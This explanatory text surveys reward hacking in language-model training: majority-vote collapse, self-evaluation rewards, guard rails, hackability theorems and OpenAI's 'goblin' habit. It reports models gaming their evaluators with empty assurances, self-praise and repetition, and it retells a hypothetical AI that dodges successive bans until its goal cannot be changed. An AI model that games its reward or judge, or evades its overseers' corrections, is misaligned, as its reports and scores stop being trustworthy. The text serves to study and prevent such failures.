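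This kind of exploration also has a serious drawback, because the model answers at random in the top regime. For the majority-vote reward, with ten answers and 16 samples, the boundaries rise to 0.36 and 0.77. The original version of majority-vote training used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. Hwang and Hwang regard this as far too low to prevent collapse, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because a KL penalty pulls towards the reference model rather than towards an even spread.

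In their model, changing the sampling temperature affects how fast collapse comes but doesn't prevent it. This fits the delay that He and colleagues saw at a temperature of 1.2.

### A bonus for rare answers

A more practical kind of exploration gives extra reward to uncommon answers. If $N_a$ of the $G$ samples for a question give answer $a$, each of them gets a bonus of

$$-c\,\log\frac{N_a}{G}$$

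Consider a model close to collapse, with $G-1$ samples that agree and one that differs. Each majority sample earns 1 for agreement plus a tiny bonus of $-c\log\frac{G-1}{G}$. The odd one out earns nothing for agreement and a bonus of $c\log G$. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the odd one out has the higher reward when

$$c\,\log(G-1) > 1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

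With 16 samples, the threshold is $1/\log 15$, or 0.37. Training keeps strengthening the majority answer below this threshold and pushes probability back to the rare one above it.

This assumes that the program adds the bonus to the reward before any rescaling. The training algorithm GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If the bonus is already in the total, the division changes the size of the push but not its direction. If the program adds the bonus afterwards, only the agreement reward goes through the division. In a group with a single dissenter, the standard deviation of that reward is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so dividing by it turns the one-point advantage of the majority into

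$$\frac{G}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

which is 4.1 for 16 samples. The bonus now has to overcome 4.1 points and not 1, and the threshold rises from 0.37 to 1.53. For a model whose answers are still spread out, the increase is smaller.

| Samples per question | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus added before the division | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Bonus added after it, answers still spread out | 1.38 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
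| Bonus added after it, model near collapse | 1.55 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.95 |

GRPO divides the differences between rewards in a group of answers by the rewards' standard deviation, but it doesn't divide the usual KL penalty. As the model's answers converge, their rewards vary less, so the division magnifies the remaining differences. This makes the penalty relatively weaker when it is most needed.

### More correct answers survive, but single tries get worse

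Hwang and Hwang tested the thresholds on a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They chose 128 problems so that half of the model's initial majority answers were wrong, and trained for 200 steps with eight samples per problem. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95 percent of the samples that gave an answer agreed. They left out problems where the model had nearly settled on one answer before training.

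Without a bonus, between 66 and 79 percent of the problems collapsed. With a bonus of 0.6 added before the division, at most 2 percent had collapsed by the end. Adding the same bonus after the division barely helped, and 62 to 77 percent collapsed. Tests of several strengths put the threshold for preventing collapse between 0.45 and 0.6 when the bonus was added before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 when it was added after, in line with the predicted 0.51 and 1.38.

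Accuracy was a different matter.

| | Single try correct | At least one of 32 tries correct | Correct after another model picks from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority voting | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
| Majority voting with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept correct answers available on more problems, but it removed almost all of the gain in single-try accuracy. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 solutions (last column), the untrained model did better than either trained one. This training therefore made results worse for developers who can run 32 tries and have a good selector.

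Exploration alone doesn't make answers more accurate. Hwang and Hwang prove that, in their model of a single question, a term that treats all answers alike never changes their order. If a wrong answer starts out ahead, exploration can limit its lead but can't put the right answer in front. Correcting a wrong majority requires information that distinguishes answers by more than how common they are.

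A model might supply part of that information itself. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) rewards answers whose intermediate steps already point towards them, and adds a bonus for less predictable reasoning. A rare answer can then outscore a common one if its reasoning is more consistent. One 3-billion-parameter model improved from 65.4 to 68.2 percent on a mathematics test. But the score still comes from the model's own probabilities, so it could favour a wrong answer that the model reaches consistently.

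### A few true answers in the reward

Information from outside the model is a stronger remedy, and a small amount may have a large effect. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems without using the correct answers. After each solution, an evaluator received the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability it gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the evaluator was the model being trained.

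Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost as fast as with true answers. When training went on for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic: they repeated the final answer over and over or contained assurances to the evaluator that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The Summary Loop's developers saw the same drift, although their score was based on a count of restored keywords and this one came from a language model's evaluation.

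A panel of evaluators didn't prevent the drift. Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four models, three of them frozen. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. The model being trained learned phrases that most of the panel accepted.

They then put the true answer into the evaluator's instructions for a small share of the training problems. Accuracy remained stable when that share was 10 percent and declined only slightly when it was 1 percent. The model never saw these answers, so it had no obvious way of telling which problems the evaluator could check.

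The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few known answers were enough. In an invented example, an empty assurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99 on 99 problems the evaluator can't check. This adds about 0.095 to the reward each time, or 9.4 in total. On the hundredth problem, the evaluator can tell that the answer is wrong and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.00001. The reward there is −11.5, compared with −0.1 for an honest correct solution, so the loss is larger than the total gain. If the reward were simply the probability of "Yes", the gain would be 8.9 and the loss 0.9, so the trick would raise the total reward. Rentschler and Roberts offer a simpler explanation, that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of what is correct.

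The result comes from one model and one set of easy problems, each with a single number as its answer. A summary can't be checked against a single number, though a developer could give the evaluator a verified list of facts for one article in a hundred.

### Stopping in time

A developer can also use a small labelled set only to decide when to stop training, as Shafayat and colleagues did. Early stopping is simple and doesn't change the reward, but it limits the gains to those made before performance peaks. As Rentschler and Roberts point out, it also doesn't fix the underlying weakness, so another round of training on the same reward can go wrong in the same way.

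The reward can't show when to stop training, and the jump in KL divergence came too late to give early warning. For summaries, the equivalent of using a labelled set would be to have people regularly rate a few dozen outputs and check for patterns across them.

### Detecting abnormal outputs

The numbers a reward model computes internally can sometimes show that an output is abnormal, even when the model gives it a high score. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) used human comparisons of responses to train a reward model to keep only the information that helps predict which response people prefer. The model condenses each response into a list of numbers, $s$, before computing the reward.

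They then compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning. GPT-4, a language model, labelled the responses that exploited the reward, for instance through excessive repetition or caution. In the condensed representation, these responses lay far from those of the original model, while normal ones stayed close. The pattern appeared with four language models and 15 datasets, but not in an ordinary reward model. The measure of distance is

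$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the original model's responses and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. With a single number, this is just how many standard deviations a response is from the average.

Miao and colleagues use the distance as both an alarm and a constraint. The alarm flags any response at a distance that fewer than 1 percent of the original model's responses should reach. A share of flagged responses well above 1 percent is a sign that training should stop. The constraint subtracts a multiple of the distance from the reward. The model can still change its wording, which a KL penalty discourages, as long as the reward model's representation of the response stays normal.

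Two versions of Llama2-7B were trained with the same reward model, one with the distance penalty and one with a KL penalty. On requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the distance-penalty version's responses in 57 percent of comparisons and the KL version's in 13 percent, with the rest tied. The difference was much smaller on prompts that tested for harmful replies, at 30 to 24 percent. GPT-4 also labelled the abnormal responses, so the evidence depends heavily on one judge.

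The method needs human comparisons to train the reward model, so a purely self-scored system can't use it. It might also miss frame-filling, because the program computes the distance for one response at a time.

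## When one shortcut is blocked, does the model find another?

A guard rail lowers the score of one kind of bad output, and training then moves the model towards the best-scoring output that remains. The guard rail is enough only if that output is also good.

Let $\tilde r(y)$ be the proxy score of an output $y$, and let $B$ be the set of outputs that a rule penalises. If the penalty is larger than the lead of the best-scoring output in $B$ over the best-scoring one outside it, the new optimum is

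$$y' = \arg\max_{y \notin B} \tilde r(y)$$

True quality doesn't appear in this formula, so $y'$ may be better or worse than the output it replaces. Here are four summaries of the article about the closed bridge, with invented scores.

| Summary | Proxy score | True quality (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| "The council closed the bridge, the council closed the bridge" | 1.6 | 2 |
| "The council talks with engineers about the bridge" | 1.4 | 1 |
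| "Council, engineers, cracks, bridge." | 1.3 | 3 |
| "The council closed the bridge after engineers found cracks" | 1.2 | 9 |

With a rule against repetition, the misleading frame scores highest, and it is worse than the loop it replaced. If the developer then penalises the frame, the keyword list scores highest. The accurate summary comes first only after a third rule, although one rule would have been enough if the summary had scored 1.5.

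Training usually stops short of the optimum, so the change is more gradual. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how. Suppose the reference model writes the four summaries equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Faults penalised | Loop | Frame | Keyword list | Accurate summary | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 11% | 4% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Loop | 0% | 67% | 24% | 9% | 2.2 |
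| Loop and frame | 0% | 0% | 73% | 27% | 4.6 |
| All three | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.0 |

When a rule penalises a summary, the other summaries gain its lost share in proportion to the shares they already have, so the first rule helps the frame most. The lead of the remaining faults over the accurate summary shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1. Later shortcuts earn less reward than earlier ones as long as the set of possible outputs stays the same.

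### Nearest unblocked strategy

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem for systems far more capable than a summarizer. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the mathematics and AI safety website Arbital, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. When it starts planning to give people heroin, the programmers add a 100-point penalty for doing so. It becomes more capable and turns to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it looks for a new one. After further bans, it considers paying people to administer the drug, then running an advertising campaign. When the programmers penalise persuasion, it returns to harmless errands until it can alter brains directly and they can no longer change its goal.

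In general, the programmers start with a goal $U_i$ whose optimum $X_i$ is bad. They add a penalty $P_i$ to get a new goal $U_{i+1}$, and the behaviour looks acceptable. When the system becomes more capable, its optimum moves to $X_{i+1}$, which closely resembles $X_i$ but falls just outside the penalty. Because the system has more options, a later shortcut can score higher than an earlier one, and a rule that worked in every test can fail after further training.

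Arbital gives three conditions for expecting this pattern:

- The system searches for whatever satisfies its criterion.
- The options are too varied for anyone to check all the alternatives close to a banned one.
- The developers have no exact definition of what they want.

If a programmer bans the centre square in noughts and crosses, no near-equivalent move is left, because the programmer can check all nine squares. Chess has too many positions to check, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need one patch after another. A summarizer trained on a proxy score meets all three conditions.

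In the comments, the researcher Paul Christiano largely agreed, but thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system that maximises a score minus ad hoc penalties, because that "looks totally doomed". The Summary Loop and many later text generators have this form. These systems are much less dangerous than the imagined AI because their developers can change the reward and train again.

The page recommends approving a list of permitted options rather than banning bad ones from a set that keeps growing. A modest example is a summarizer that can only choose which words of a sentence to keep.

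### When can a proxy not be hacked?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer could rule out such failures altogether. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

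where $J$ is the average reward a policy earns. Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but makes things worse. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, at 1 point each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic (worth 1 to the owner) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (worth 2). So leaving things out of a score is safe only if together they matter no more than any single thing the score includes.

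The requirement is much harder to meet for a language model, which assigns probabilities, than for the robot, which either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose a model can write three summaries with true qualities of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy gives them 0, 1 and 1. The proxy never ranks a worse summary above a better one. But a policy that writes the worst and the best summary half the time each averages 1.5 in quality and 0.5 on the proxy, while one that always writes the middle summary scores 1 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers quality.

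Skalse and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If a set of policies includes small changes in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This remains true for sets limited to policies that already score close to the maximum, or to nearly deterministic ones. A proxy with a guard rail added is still a proxy, so the theorem applies to it too. However, a real network can't represent every possible set of probabilities, so the result is only a rough guide to what training can reach.

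According to the original theorem, a finite set of policies always has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies must not all differ along a single line. For example, if they differ only in how often they write one sentence in place of another, a linear reward can only rise or fall with that frequency, so two rewards either agree completely or conflict. The theorem is of limited practical help because its proof builds the proxy by gradually changing the true reward, and nobody can write down the true reward for summaries.

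Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking in practice. The definition counts any disagreement between the two rewards, even about policies that training would almost certainly never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, and calls the proxy hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. By this standard, a summarizer could develop some bad habits without its score counting as hackable, as long as its summaries were still better overall than before training.

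### Do narrow tasks have fewer shortcuts?

We can't tell from these results how many faults would raise the score on a particular task. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token summaries, but most are irrelevant. A fault matters only if summaries with it outscore good ones and the model writes them often enough for training to reinforce the fault. A task with short outputs and a narrow purpose may have only a few such faults, and a few rules could cover them.

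Some earlier cases fit this reply. Length penalties ended the padded emotion lists in *AffectGPT-RL*, and the sentence-shortening model stopped keeping weekday names once doing so lowered its reward. In both cases, the next-best output was much the same text without the fault.

The Summary Loop's results are less encouraging. Its final summaries rarely broke its rules, but many had other faults. Some repeated themselves in slightly different words, which is the kind of close substitute for a blocked shortcut that Arbital's argument would lead us to expect. Without a comparison run, we can't tell whether the rules made these faults more common.

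### From too many critiques to identical ones

Sequences of fixes within one project are better evidence. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique two responses and choose the better one. The usual reward depends only on the choice, which a model can often guess correctly because there are only two options. When leading models chose correctly, their critiques were flawed 20 to 30 percent of the time.

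They therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled those written by people. They tested several ways to measure the resemblance on 49 labelled examples. The most accurate was *recall*, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. With the strongest scoring model, it was correct on 46 of the 49 examples, one more than the best method based on F1. In training, however, the model learned to write too many critiques so that it would cover as many human points as possible. The reward went up, but benchmark results got worse. The most accurate score on a fixed set of examples can still be a poor training target, because those examples don't include the outputs that training will produce.

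F1 also counts *precision*, the share of the model's critiques that match a human one, so irrelevant critiques now lowered the score. After longer training with F1, and with a model trained to predict the F1-based reward, the critiquing model developed another fault: it wrote the same critique over and over. Its responses became very long, the critique reward rose implausibly, and it chose the better response less often.

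Wang and colleagues don't explain why copies raised the reward, but the formula suggests a reason. Suppose a human critic made two points and the model writes four critiques, one of which matches. Recall is 1/2, precision is 1/4, and F1 is 0.33. If the model repeats the matching critique six more times and the scoring model counts every copy, precision rises to 7/10 and F1 to 0.58. The extra reward was all or nothing, with a threshold of 0.5, so the copies would raise it from zero to its full value.

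The developers then instructed the scoring model to check first whether the critiques repeated the same arguments. They don't report how much repetition remained, but their final model used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 1,633 for a model rewarded only for its choices. A complete return to repetitive critiques is therefore unlikely.

This sequence fits the blocked-optimum argument well. Each change removed the fault the developers had seen, and the next fault arose from something the new score still did not measure. The sequence also shows that some fixes are worth making even if more are needed later, since the finished model chose the better response more often than the model trained without the critique reward.

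### A model that praises its own output

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that simulates computer environments. For instance, it predicts what a terminal would print after a given command. A judge model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and realism, and the reward was the sum of the ratings. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. The ratings rose, but the simulation did not become more faithful.

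Its developers responded in three ways.

- For some of the data, a program checked the prediction and gave 0 or 25 points, regardless of the judge's opinion.
- The judge had to compare any content with only one correct form, such as the output of a fixed calculation, with the real output exactly. Praise in that part of a prediction earned nothing.
- Another program extracted the prediction from the rest of the model's text, so the judge never saw praise in the model's reasoning.

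These measures limit what the judge sees and how much its opinion counts, rather than banning particular phrases, which the model could have evaded by rewording its praise. But praise could still influence the judge where a prediction has no single correct form. Higher ratings from the judge may also outweigh a failed check by the program. The developers combined the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of 9 to 1. If those are weights, passing the check adds 2.5 points and each extra rating point adds 0.9, so raising three ratings by a point each would make up for failing it.

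The developers say training was stable with this combination, but they don't report how much self-praise there was before and after. They also tried rewards that depended more directly on comparison with the real output. In one, the judge chose which of two predictions was closer to it, but training improved slowly because the reward was only 0 or 1 and often unreliable. Closing a loophole can therefore leave a score too coarse to learn from.

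Which shortcut a model finds can also depend on chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as the reward. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. In one run, the model learned to announce "a full Band 10/10", while in others it came to claim human-like feelings or write strings of hyphenated words. A developer who had seen only the first of these runs might have banned self-praise and missed the other behaviors. Zhong calls this a toy project. The reward had no criteria, so a more specific score would probably allow less variety.

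### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case in a deployed assistant is ChatGPT's increased use of the word "goblin". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across a few of them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, which did not seem alarming at the time.

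With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more frequent, and a second investigation found where they were concentrated. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic. It accounted for 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with this personality as without it:

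$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78$$

The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally gave higher scores to outputs with these words. Playful metaphors were one way to earn a high score, and those with creatures happened to score especially well.

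The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to responses with them. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. A habit can spread between personalities, as it can between questions, because they share parameters. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which some of the model's outputs became examples for later supervised training, which made it more likely to repeat the same words. The examples used for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further searching also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

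OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids the model from mentioning the six creatures, which it lists by name, or any other animal unless clearly relevant to the request.

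The instruction's wording guards against the nearest unblocked strategy, since a ban on goblins alone might have led the model to mention trolls more often. But the instruction applies only while the model writes and doesn't remove the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena, a service that lets people compare models, as confirming that creature words rose in its own traffic, where GPT-5.5 ran without such an instruction.

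### Why a count of common words would miss it

The Summary Loop's threshold for frame-filling is the same word in the same position in more than half of recent outputs, and the goblins were far below it. Even if every Nerdy response had contained exactly one goblin, that personality would have produced 2.5 mentions per 100 responses of all kinds, and the total would have been about 3.75. The mentions would also have appeared in different positions. The true rate was probably far lower, since the same post's author spent about an hour on simple one-question chats without getting a goblin.

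Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because plenty of harmless words are more common than "goblin". The sign of trouble was the change from earlier models, and small changes in rare words are visible only in large samples. Suppose the word used to occur in 1 of every 1,000 responses and now occurs in 2.75 of every 1,000, a rise of 175 percent.

| Responses from each model | Expected before | Expected after | Difference in standard deviations |
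|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.75 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 27.5 | 2.9 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 275 | 9.0 |

A sample of 10,000 responses would be enough to detect the increase if a developer already suspected the word "goblin". A developer checking 50,000 words would need closer to 100,000 responses, because in the smaller sample chance alone would produce roughly a hundred increases that large. The developer would also have to decide which real increases were faults, because a new model may use a word more often for good reasons.

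### Rules, retrained detectors and repaired rewards

A fixed rule takes little compute, and a developer can predict exactly what it will penalise, so it suits faults that a program can define completely, such as a missing end marker. Its weakness is that it keeps penalising the same things while the model's outputs change.

A detector can keep up with new shortcuts if it is retrained as the model changes, as the fluency judge in *Keep it Simple* is. Wang and colleagues measured the benefit with a model that predicted the critique reward for examples without human critiques. Its accuracy stayed high when they updated it at every step on new outputs, but declined steadily when they trained it once and froze it while the model writing the critiques kept changing. The procedure, including the comparison with human critiques, made each training step 26 percent slower for their smaller model and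 17 percent slower for the larger one.

But a retrained detector learns any errors in its labels. If the F1 comparison scores ten copies of one critique highly, the detector will learn to do the same, and its measured accuracy will still look excellent. That may be why identical critiques appeared even with this detector in use. A detector trained to tell human text from generated text doesn't depend on such a score, but it may penalise harmless differences as well as faults.

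Repairing the reward removes the incentive for the fault. Changing recall to F1 lowered the score of every response padded with irrelevant critiques, whatever the wording, and removing the Nerdy reward ended the advantage of all creature words. In the table of four summaries, a repair would score the accurate summary above the other three without a separate rule for each. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves for one repair method that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. This rules out hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but the policy may still be far from the best possible.

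To fix a reward, developers need to know which part of it is causing the problem. OpenAI found the part by comparing rewards for outputs with and without the suspect words. This test works for any pattern a program can recognise, even a rare one. Developers of a summarizer could test "talks with" in the same way, to see whether the coverage or fluency part of the reward favours the phrase. They would also need to check any training data the model wrote under the old reward, because correcting the reward doesn't remove examples of the habit from that data.
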